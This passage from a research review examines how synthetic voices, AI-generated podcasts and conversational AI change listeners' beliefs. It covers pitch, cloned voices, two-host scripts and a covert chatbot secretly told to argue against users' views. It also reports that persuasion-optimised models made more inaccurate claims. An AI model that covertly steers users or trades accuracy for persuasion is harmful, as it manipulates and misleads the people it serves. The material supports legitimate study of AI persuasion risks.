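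The persuasive readings raised the average rating from 5.01 to 5.17, an effect size of 0.15. This effect was small and only just statistically significant, but three later experiments produced similar results.

| Listeners | What the speaker recommended | Effect of the persuasive reading | What else the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 713 | A television | d = 0.15 | A notice that the manufacturer had paid the speaker |
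| 1,104 | A television | d = 0.18 | Whether the speaker admitted wanting to persuade |
| 1,086 | A psychological task | d = 0.28 | Whether the speaker had tried to write persuasively |
| 1,313 | A psychological task | 81% chose the task, against 76% | Nothing |

In the two later experiments, the speakers tried the task themselves and wrote their own short reviews. Trying to write persuasively did not help them, which makes the effect of their voices more impressive. The final experiment is the only one of the four that measured a choice instead of an opinion. The researchers chose its only two speakers because their volume changed by a typical amount and the rest of their delivery changed little.

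The notice about payment lowered ratings by about as much as a persuasive reading raised them (d = 0.16). When speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television, ratings fell by twice as much (d = 0.32). Neither warning significantly weakened the effect of the voice.

A warning could have halved the voice's influence without either experiment detecting it, so the results don't show that warnings leave that influence unchanged. Testing whether a warning weakens the effect means comparing two small effects, which takes a very large sample. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that comparison was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second, larger than the effects themselves.

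Other evidence suggests that a persuasive voice probably doesn't work only because listeners fail to notice it. In the third and fourth experiments, listeners were more inclined to say that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them when they heard a persuasive reading (d = 0.22 and 0.29), but on average they were still more persuaded. In the fourth experiment, they also rated these speakers as more sincere (d = 0.43). People do not seem to mind an enthusiastic voice, although the persuasion knowledge model implies that they would resist more when they notice an attempt to persuade them.

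Van Zant and Berger think the voice persuades by making the speaker sound confident. The persuasive readers did sound more confident in every experiment, and adjusting for perceived confidence removed most or all of the effect on listeners' attitudes. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers measured perceived confidence but did not manipulate it. Listeners who liked the television for some other reason may have judged the reviewer more confident as a result.

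The fourth experiment also tested why confidence might persuade. Persuasive readers seemed more knowledgeable about the task (d = 0.39). Once the researchers controlled for confidence, however, seeming knowledgeable did not predict listeners' choices, while seeming to have really enjoyed the task did. This makes sense for a recommendation, where enthusiasm is a form of evidence. Van Zant and Berger suggest that signs of competence may matter more when listeners want a correct answer, as they usually do from an expert.

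This reasoning fails for a synthetic voice, because nobody enjoyed the task or holds the opinion. Labeling the voice as synthetic might therefore remove the reason to be impressed by its enthusiasm, whereas a notice about payment does not. These experiments used only human speakers, so they cannot show whether a label would have this effect.

The researchers also analysed the sound of the recordings. When speakers tried to persuade, they spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, and varied their volume more. Only loudness and variation in volume were associated with more favourable attitudes. Adjusting for these two features reduced the standardised effect of a persuasive reading only from 0.10 to 0.09, so most of the effect must come from other aspects of the delivery. In a follow-up with clip-on microphones, speakers were only about one decibel louder when they were trying to persuade,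 and podcast listeners set their own volume.

### Pitch and pace

Software can now change one feature of a recording and leave the rest nearly unchanged, which isolates the effect of that feature better than asking people to read differently. Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023), in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, recorded three women and three men in Turkish and shifted the pitch of each recording up and down by about 20 hertz. They presented the two versions to 185 students as rival candidates. When both candidates made the same promise about public spending, the lower voice won 64.5% of the votes. It won 69% when the voices were male and 60% when they were female.

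The students also heard the voices one at a time saying "Please vote for me". They rated the lower-pitched version about 9 percentage points higher for competence and 5 points higher for trustworthiness. Earlier studies had also linked low voices with perceived competence, but their findings on trustworthiness were mixed. Cinar and Kıbrıs cite research that found no relationship between politicians' pitch and their ability as leaders. Listeners therefore appear to be relying on a cue that contains little information about ability, and that anyone creating a synthetic expert can adjust.

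A rival who promised more money could cancel the advantage of a lower voice. Between men, the advantage disappeared when the rival promised 10,000 lira per person and the lower-voiced candidate promised 9,800. Between women, it took a difference of 1,000 lira. The students heard pairs of short recordings that differed in almost nothing else, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much pitch matters in a real campaign. It also measured votes and impressions rather than belief, and a listener might find a deep-voiced speaker competent without believing a particular claim.

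Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their pitch when they tried to persuade, but the higher pitch had no detectable effect on listeners. This doesn't contradict the voting results. A person who speaks with more energy is still recognisably the same person, whereas the Turkish students thought they were choosing between two people.

Results on speed are mixed. Van Zant and Berger found no effect, but they cite older experiments in which faster speech and fewer pauses were more persuasive. They also cite evidence that listeners associate fast speech, few pauses and a falling tone at the end of a sentence with competence. Fast speech also gives listeners less time to think. Stephen Smith and David Shaffer found in 1991 that speeding up a message made it harder for people to argue against a position they disliked, but also harder to think of reasons for one they liked. Speed can therefore make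 a message more persuasive to people who disagree with it and less persuasive to people who already agree.

The hesitations that make the hosts of AI-generated podcasts sound human may also make them sound less competent, if the older research on pauses applies to synthetic hosts. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether listeners think the host is hesitating to think or because it doesn't know the answer. None of these experiments tested this with synthetic hosts.

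### Male and female AI voices on the phone

*The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with an AI agent that tried to change their view on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Men and women tend to argue in different ways, so with human speakers it is hard to separate the effect of a woman's voice from the effect of what she says. Using AI agents removed that difference in how the speakers argued.

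Overall, the male and female voices were about equally persuasive. With more than 2,000 people per voice, the experiment should usually have detected a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, so any general advantage is probably tiny. Men's voices are usually much lower than women's, so the male voice should have been more persuasive if low pitch alone changed people's minds. The higher competence ratings that listeners give low voices may therefore not predict persuasion well, although listeners may also judge pitch by what is normal for each gender.

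Despite the overall result, female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices did not show the same drop. A developer's choice of voice for a synthetic expert could thus affect how persuasive it is on some topics, even if the arguments stay the same.

### Text and voice assistants

Experiments that compare voice assistants with text assistants have produced conflicting results. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had 212 people interact with an assistant that recommended a camera. Some used text, some heard a standard synthetic voice, and some heard a voice whose prosody fitted what the user already knew, stressing new information and passing lightly over what they had already heard, as speakers normally do. This last voice gave people a better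 opinion of the brand than text did. Participants also found it more human-like and felt it addressed them more personally, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the advantage.

In an earlier preregistered experiment by Carolin Ischen and colleagues (2022), by contrast, the 450 participants found the text assistant more human-like than the voice assistant. Those who found an assistant more human-like also thought better of the brand. The voice assistant also took more mental effort to use.

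Speech quality is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Voorveld and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech must reach a certain standard before people respond to it as human-like. If they are right, older studies in which voice did poorly may not apply to current speech models, which produce far more natural intonation. But their study had only about 70 people in each group, so its estimate of the advantage is imprecise. Having a better opinion of a camera brand is also quite different from believing a factual claim.

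In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured belief by asking participants to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the statement with OpenAI's GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. Those in the audio group could speak and hear the replies. The audio group's agreement moved significantly further in the AI's direction than that of a control group who discussed unrelated topics.

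This shows that a spoken conversation with an AI can change opinions, at least briefly. It is very weak evidence about the effect of sound, because the audio group had 24 people, the reported totals imply only nine in the control group, and the listeners could read a transcript on screen as they talked. Moore and colleagues also report significant changes in belief after typed conversations, but they do not test whether audio changed beliefs more than text.

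### Voices in real sales calls

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. No voice worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a flirtatious one. How old the voice sounded made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

Results also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. With so many subgroups, some of these differences could be due to chance, so the specific patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The finding that no single voice worked best in every case is more convincing because it agrees with the phone experiment on politics.

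Plain statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing in these trials. This was one of the clearer results, though it concerns wording rather than sound. A great strength of the trials is that they used real calls, unlike the studies with the camera recommendation or the vote between recordings. But they are evidence of how customers respond to a sales pitch, and an expert explaining a medical trial asks listeners for something different.

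### A copy of the listener's own voice

Voice cloning lets an AI speak to people in their own voice. *Digital Lyrebirds* tested how this affects trust using the investment game, a standard experiment in economics. In the usual version, a player receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies this amount, often by three, and the partner decides how much to return. Both can end up better off, but the partner can keep everything, so the amount sent measures trust.

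In these experiments, participants trusted their partner, an AI agent, significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, apparently partly because the clone made the agent seem similar to them. The effect was greater when the audio was clearer and of better quality, which suggests it will grow as cloning improves.

The researchers also varied whether participants learned that their partner was an AI, and found no evidence that this disclosure weakened the effect of the cloned voice. As with the notice about payment, that does not prove it had no such effect. Disclosure could also lower trust in every voice equally and leave the clone's advantage intact, so a regulator would want to know how it affects both overall trust and that advantage. Telling people that an AI has copied their voice might provoke a much stronger reaction than telling them only that they are dealing with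 an AI.

Similarity to the listener can matter even without cloning. In 2001, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee had introverts and extroverts listen to book reviews in two obviously artificial voices. One was louder, faster and higher, to suggest an extrovert, and the other was quieter, slower and lower. People responded more favourably to the voice that matched their own personality, and to the review it read. Together with the cloning result, this suggests that the most trusted voice may differ between listeners, which would also explain why field experiments fail to find a single best voice.

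A podcast for a mass audience cannot take much advantage of this, but a voice agent could, because it hears the listener speak. However, the investment game measures willingness to risk money, not belief in factual claims. It is an open question whether people would also believe more of what they heard in their own voice.

### What changes along with the sound

These studies reached different results partly because they isolated sound in different ways. In the table, "other differences" are features besides sound that could have affected the result.

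| Study | Planned comparison | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chaiken | Text, audio or video | Readers could set their pace and reread, though words and total time were the same |
| Van Zant and Berger | Normal or persuasive reading | Pace, pitch and volume all changed together; words stayed the same |
| Cinar and Kıbrıs | Higher or lower pitch | Almost none when the promises were equal |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Male or female AI voice | The words of each conversation, despite the shared prompt |
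| Voorveld and colleagues | Text, standard voice or voice with fitted prosody | Reading and listening speeds in comparisons with text |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoken debate or unrelated conversation | Topic and arguments; listeners also saw a transcript |
| Jia and colleagues | Tone, apparent age and gender of the voice | Some comparisons changed the wording instead |
| *Digital Lyrebirds* | Clone of the participant's voice or another voice | Familiarity, which comes with the clone |

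Interaction is the hardest of these to control. If people interrupt a female-sounding agent more often, or answer it more sharply, the agent will say different things in response. The phone experiment correctly measures the total effect of choosing that voice, but part of the effect may come from what the agent said after people reacted to it. A fixed recording prevents this but is less like a real conversation.

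Length may also work against voice agents. Moore and colleagues capped each audio clip at 30 seconds, which is about 75 words at a normal speaking rate. A typed reply can be several times longer, and people read faster than they listen. AI seems to persuade mainly through the facts and evidence it supplies, so a spoken reply may lose more by including fewer of them than it gains from a confident voice. A 15-minute podcast does not have this limit.

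## Experiments that compare conversation with a single speaker

A synthetic expert can speak alone, talk with another speaker while the audience listens, or talk with the listener. Most AI-generated podcasts use the second format, and chatbots and voice agents use the third. Listeners can object or ask what a term means only in the third, so results for one of these two formats may not hold for the other.

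In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark showed that people understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they overhear it. One person described abstract shapes so that a partner could put a matching set in order, and an overhearer tried to do the same task from those descriptions. Overhearers made more mistakes even though they heard every word, apparently because only the partner could keep asking until a description made sense. A podcast's second host also asks questions, but the scriptwriter chooses them, so they may not be the ones a listener would ask.

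### When speakers seem unaware of their audience

Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger ran the classic experiment on overheard persuasion in 1962. Stanford students touring a psychology laboratory tried "blind listening" on graduate students who were supposedly using the next room as a lounge. The visitors actually heard a six-minute tape in which the speakers cited non-existent studies to argue that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Half of the groups thought the speakers knew that people were listening, and the other half thought the speakers did not know.

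A week later, the students filled in a questionnaire that seemed to come from the National Institutes of Health. Those who thought the speakers didn't know they were listening had moved further towards the speakers' view. The usual explanation is that people who don't know you are listening can't be trying to influence you.

Everyone in this experiment heard the same conversation, and the researchers varied only whether the speakers seemed to know they had an audience. Textbooks often cite the result as evidence that overheard conversation is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether two speakers persuade more than one. Podcast hosts know they have an audience, so a podcast resembles the less persuasive condition. A synthetic recording that someone passes off as a leaked phone call would be much closer to the condition in which the speakers seemed unaware of their audience.

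The effect also seems to have limits. In a follow-up to the experiment, *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, Brock and Becker (1965) found that overhearing gave no advantage to messages that went against listeners' views. The usual reading of this research is that overhearing helps mainly when the topic matters to listeners and they welcome the conclusion, as smokers would have welcomed the claim that smoking was safe.

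### Learning from other people's conversations

There is better evidence that overheard dialogue helps people understand. Listeners identifying an object from a description do better when the description comes from a dialogue than from a monologue. One possible reason is that two people talking about the same thing settle on a shared way of describing it, which psychologists call entrainment, and that this process selects better descriptions.

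In *Overhearing Dialogues and Monologues*, Fox Tree, Tolins and Zeamer (2018) tested this explanation and found it insufficient. Descriptions from dialogues were easier to understand, but comprehension of both dialogues and monologues also depended on how often different speakers described the object in the same way. They concluded that the descriptions partners settle on are not objectively better. If so, some of dialogue's advantage may come from ordinary wording, which a well-written monologue could also use.

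Education researchers call learning from someone else's lesson vicarious learning. In 2006, Scotty Craig and colleagues taught students with a computerised tutor. Some students heard a monologue, while others heard a virtual student ask a question that called for an explanation before each sentence of the lesson. Those who heard the questions learned more than those who heard the monologue, those who heard a recording of the tutor's ordinary dialogue, and those who worked with the tutor themselves. This suggests that a second voice is useful mainly when it asks good questions. In 2017, Michelene Chi and colleagues also found that students learned more from videos of a tutor working with a student than from videos of a tutor explaining alone.

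These results are encouraging for educational podcasts. But Hovland and Weiss found that people can learn a message without accepting it, so a second host who helps listeners follow a false explanation may not make them accept it.

The second speaker's reactions may influence belief more directly. Chaiken (1980) cites two experiments in which people were less persuaded by a message when they overheard an audience disapprove of it than when they overheard approval. Chaiken suggests that people may use a rule of thumb that a consensus is probably right. Tolins, in *Dialogue Comprehension*, describes how perceiving that people share an opinion can bias a listener's later memory of what they said, and decisions based on that memory. A second podcast host's "wow" or "exactly" could therefore affect what listeners remember as well as how lively the programme sounds.

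### Raising an objection and answering it

A second host also makes it easy to bring up the other side. Researchers call a message that mentions opposing arguments two-sided, whether it answers those arguments or only acknowledges them. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that outside advertising, two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that only acknowledged them were less persuasive and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis by Mike Allen had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order of persuasiveness.

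O'Keefe's analysis covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to the popular summary *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. That title is too simple, because a speaker who concedes a weakness without answering it may lose support. A podcast host who says "to be fair, the trial was small" therefore probably helps the case only if someone then explains why the result still holds.

Even the right kind of two-sided message should make little difference to persuasion. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to mention the other side. The choices produced statistically significant differences, but these were small, and persuaders could not count on them even when they knew the conditions that were supposed to matter.

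### One claim written two ways

A script can put all these techniques into a few lines. Here is an invented claim about pencils, written as a monologue with each credibility cue in italics:

> Pencils write darker if you store them point down. Over a few weeks, the graphite creeps towards the tip (*a mechanism*). A stationery laboratory tested 200 pencils, and the lines came out 12% darker (*borrowed expertise and an exact figure*). Hard pencils barely change (*a concession*). If you like a dark line, turn your pencils over (*confident advice*).

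The same claim could become a conversation between a guest who explains and a host who doubts:

> "Pencils write darker if you store them point down," says the guest. The host laughs. "Hang on, graphite's a solid. How does it move?" (*the question a listener might ask*) "I thought that too," says the guest (*a former sceptic*), "but over a few weeks it creeps towards the tip" (*a mechanism, presented as an answer*). "And somebody's actually tested this?" asks the host (*a request for evidence*). "A stationery laboratory tested 200 pencils, and the lines came out 12% darker" (*an appeal to expertise and an exact figure*). "With any pencil?" asks the host. "No, um, hard ones barely change" (*a concession and a human-sounding hesitation*). "Right, I'm turning mine over tonight," says the host (*the doubter agrees*).

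The conversation contains no more evidence than the monologue. The host asks how a solid can move, and the guest replies that it does, without explaining how. But the exchange sounds like an objection followed by an answer, so a listener who had the same doubt may feel that someone has dealt with it. The meta-analyses compare messages that answer objections with messages that don't, so they don't show how well a reply works when it only sounds like an answer.

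The host's change of mind is also no evidence for the claim, because one language model could have written the doubt, the reply and the agreement in a single draft. If the host were a real sceptic, the change of mind would show that a second person had considered the claim and found it convincing.

Software can produce such exchanges in bulk. Chun, Terrisse and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, used a language model and synthetic voices to make 600 short dialogues about political claims, half of them false, for testing fact-checking software. In some, one speaker promotes the claim while the other asks probing questions, as in the pencil script. In 140 others, both speakers believe the claim and agree. Chun and colleagues suggest that repeated agreement, or even a neutral reply, can act as an endorsement. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on listeners.

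None of these studies compares what people believe after hearing the same synthetic script as a monologue or as a two-host exchange. Craig and colleagues used a similar design with a virtual tutor, but they measured learning. A proper test would also need a third version, in which one speaker raises and answers the objections alone, so that researchers could tell whether any difference came from the second voice or from the objections. They would also have to make the versions equally long, because the pencil conversation is longer than the monologue. Researchers experimenting with AI-generated podcasts have mostly studied other questions.

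### Talking with an AI or reading its message

Researchers have compared conversations that the audience joins with messages from a single speaker, but only in writing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a model that argued for it. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.

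A message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a single message. Smaller studies had not found such a clear advantage, but the result of these experiments is more trustworthy because they were larger. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

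Participants in the conversations could reply, but they probably also received more arguments. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more fact-checkable claims. Across persuasion strategies, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. At that rate, about ten extra claims would match the whole advantage of conversation. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, but a long monologue might gain much of the same advantage by including more of them.

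Tailoring seems to explain less of it. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.4 points on average. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of answering doubts as participants raised them, which is different from knowing their opinions in advance.

The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and would raise the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%.

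The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is only mildly reassuring, because listeners still hear the false claims along with the true ones.

Other comparisons of AI conversation with one-way messages are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the advertisements also differed from the conversations in author, length and style, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of being able to reply.

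### Why AI beat expert human persuaders

If the number of claims matters so much, AI should have an advantage over people in any written conversation, because it writes much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

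The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. It moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising company and 8.2 points further than members of the public. In the final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and canvassers raised it by 7p.

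In the second experiment, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters by having them study their old conversations and letting them see what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its whole advantage over them when it had to write at a human pace.

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
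|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. These results suggest that the AI won by supplying more information, not by being more charming or skilful. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

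A voice agent would lose much of this advantage, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud. A human debater could say in about 20 seconds what took a minute and a half to type. Speech should therefore shrink the AI's advantage over human experts, perhaps to nothing, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. If people are persuaded by the volume of information, a 15-minute podcast of well over 2,000 words could be as persuasive as a conversation with a voice agent, even though it can't respond to the listener.

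Listeners would have little protection against errors. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

In September 2026, the researchers again contacted participants from the three opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants from the donation experiment decided whether to give again, the researchers detected no difference between those who had talked with the AI and those who had talked with canvassers.

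### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a subject they had not chosen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI is extremely persuasive in studies, but that there is no evidence yet of similar effects outside them. One likely reason is that people seldom have this kind of conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could mention the policy briefly, at most once per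 conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the normal chatbot, and some then had a single conversation with a second chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect amounted to about 1 percentage point of support and the conversation's to about 21. The 1-point effect was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

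The two treatments differed in many ways besides whether the persuasion was open or covert, so their results don't show that open persuasion is 20 times as effective.

| | Covert campaign | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Came up in about 3.4% of conversations | Set by the researchers |
| Exposure | 40% of participants never saw the policy mentioned | Part of the final survey |
| Typical amount said about the policy | 54 words in each conversation that raised it | 212 words |
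| Chatbot | One that participants had used for weeks | A new one inside a survey |
| Opinion measured | At the end of eight weeks | Immediately afterwards |

Lack of exposure accounts for only some of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that the covert campaign moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, far less than the open conversation did. Timing probably matters too. Among people who had a natural opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A sentence or two in passing may be too little to persuade people.

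A smaller test within the same project supports this interpretation. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had secretly told it to give some participants a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion was much more effective when people were already discussing the subject.

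People also noticed when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and changed their minds anyway. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than other participants rated a chatbot that discussed the autumn. The persuasion knowledge model would predict strong resistance, but the persuasive effect was large despite any resistance. Even the covert version seemed slightly more biased to participants than the normal chatbot, and they were a little less willing to keep using it.

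People who listen to an AI-generated podcast have usually chosen its subject, so the hosts of a slanted one can argue their side for 15 minutes without waiting for the subject to come up. In that respect, a podcast resembles the social media test more than the campaign about basic income. But all of these conversations took place with a chatbot that could respond to the person, which podcast hosts can't do.

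## Experiments with AI-generated podcasts

Few researchers have played AI-generated podcasts to people and then measured what they believed. Of the two experiments that come closest, one used a false health claim and the other used slanted programmes on disputed subjects. Other researchers have studied whether listeners trust synthetic hosts, or how much students learn from them.

These experiments use the kind of recording that people now hear in everyday life, which older research could not do. But they mostly compare whole products, such as a podcast and an article, so any difference in results could come from the voices, the conversation or the script.

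### A false podcast about sunscreen

*AI-Podcast Misinformation* is the most direct test of whether a false AI-generated podcast can mislead people. The experiment divided 500 participants into five groups. The control group heard a neutral podcast, and another group read a misleading article. The other three groups heard an AI-generated podcast that raised false concerns about nanoparticles, the microscopic mineral particles in some sunscreens. One of these three groups received no warning. Another first received a passive inoculation, which explained how AI-generated information can deceive people, and the third first received an active inoculation, which added an educational activity to the explanation.

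Without a warning, the podcast and the article increased mistaken beliefs by similar amounts. Nanoparticles suit this kind of test because credibility tends to matter most when people have no settled opinion, and few people have one about nanoparticles.

The similar results don't rule out a modest difference. If participants were split evenly, each group had about 100 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment can therefore rule out a podcast being far more persuasive than an article, but it could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one human speakers gained from a persuasive tone in Van Zant and Berger's recordings.

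The result also doesn't show that sound has no effect, because a lively script could make up for listeners taking in less than readers do. No participants heard human hosts make the same false claims, so the experiment cannot show whether AI-generated audio misleads people more than ordinary audio does. If audio is no more persuasive than text, its main danger may be that it reaches people while they are driving or cooking and can't read.

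### Warnings before the podcast

Both inoculations weakened the podcast's effect on beliefs about sunscreen, but neither removed it. Only the passive version significantly lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information. This is not enough to conclude that the active version taught people to examine particular claims without making them suspicious of everything AI produces, which would be the ideal outcome, because the two versions' effects on trust could still be nearly the same.

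A companion experiment in *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* gives another reason for caution. With the same kinds of inoculation, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated article about the same sunscreen claim. This time both kinds of inoculation lowered general trust, and the active kind had larger effects. Earlier experiments with 1,223 people, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, produced another pattern.

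| Message and inoculation | General trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the misleading message |
|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen podcast, passive | Lower | Weaker, but still present |
| Sunscreen podcast, active | No significant change | Weaker, but still present |
| Sunscreen article, passive | Lower | Weaker, but still present |
| Sunscreen article, active | Lower | Weaker, but still present |
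| Earlier articles, explanation only | Lower | No significant change |

Trust in AI therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether people have resisted a particular falsehood. A warning about AI gives listeners a reason to doubt the source but doesn't tell them what is wrong with the claim, so someone can agree that AI makes things up and still feel uneasy about sunscreen. A researcher who measured only general trust would have wrongly concluded that the explanation in the earlier experiments helped people resist the falsehoods and that the activity before the podcast did not.

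None of the groups in the podcast experiment heard an accurate programme after a warning, so it is unclear whether the inoculations helped people tell false claims from true ones or made them doubt whatever the hosts said. A warning about AI can also help only people who realise that the hosts are synthetic, and somebody who passes off a fake doctor as real will try to hide that.

### Slanted programmes and slanted search results

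In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured opinions on disputed subjects rather than belief in a falsehood. They chose six statements, some highly controversial ("Abortion should be legal") and some less so ("Obesity is a disease"). For each statement, they had NotebookLM make one podcast that concentrated on sources in favour, one that concentrated on sources against and one that balanced the two. Two of the researchers separately rated all 18 podcasts and agreed closely on which way each leaned. The team also built supportive, opposing and balanced search engine results pages (SERPs) for each statement, each with a short AI-written overview.

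The researchers recruited 550 Americans aged 18 to 50 and analysed responses from 483, after removing those who had paid little attention to both the results page and the podcast. Each participant considered one statement. About half heard the podcast first, and the others used the page first. Each participant's podcast and page had the same slant. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from −3 to +3 at the start, between the page and the podcast, and at the end.

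Among people who started with the podcast, a supportive programme moved attitudes 0.64 points further in favour of the statement than a balanced one (p = .04). The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 1.25, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

This was one of eight such comparisons, and only two were significant. Even if none of the slants had an effect, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

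Grouping these comparisons by what people had just heard or read is more revealing than grouping them by the order in which people read the page and heard the podcast, as Wang and colleagues do. In the table, a plus sign means attitudes moved further in favour of the statement than with balanced material, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

| What people had just heard or read | Supportive slant | Opposing slant |
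|---|---|---|
| Podcast, before the results page | +0.64* | −0.44 |
| Podcast, after the results page | +0.17 | −0.51* |
| Results page, before the podcast | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Results page, after the podcast | −0.28 | −0.17 |

If slanted material works as intended, the values in the supportive column should be positive and those in the opposing column negative. The podcasts fit this pattern in all four comparisons and produced both significant results. The results pages fit it in only one comparison.

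The podcasts look even more persuasive when the two slants are compared with each other. Attitudes differed by about 1.1 points between supportive and opposing programmes when the podcast came first, and by about 0.7 points when it came second. Wang and colleagues do not report a test of these differences, but a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives margins of error of about 0.6 and 0.4 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either difference, but nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

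Even so, this is poor evidence that audio is more persuasive than text. Each results page drew on ten sources, five on each side, and the slanted pages just listed one side's results first. Participants could click on any result. For the slanted podcasts, the researchers told NotebookLM to focus on the sources that held one view, so listeners heard a much more one-sided case than search users saw. A written summary with the same slant might have had the same effect.

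The script can also affect listeners' emotions when all the voices are synthetic. In *GenPod* (2024), 65 people heard AI-generated news podcasts with constructive or non-constructive framing, and the constructive framing reduced negative emotions more. This experiment and the comparison between slants are evidence that the editorial choices behind a synthetic programme matter, apart from any effect of the voices. A NotebookLM user can make those choices with one sentence of instructions, which someone who receives only the audio file does not see.

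Wang and colleagues also paid participants 25 pence for each correct answer to five questions about the page and five about the podcast. This was a sensible way to make people listen, but someone playing a podcast on their commute has no such incentive. The researchers measured attitudes straight afterwards. Because every group received information, some of the roughly 58% of participants whose attitude changed may simply have answered the same question differently the next time.

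### Why the reported order effect is doubtful

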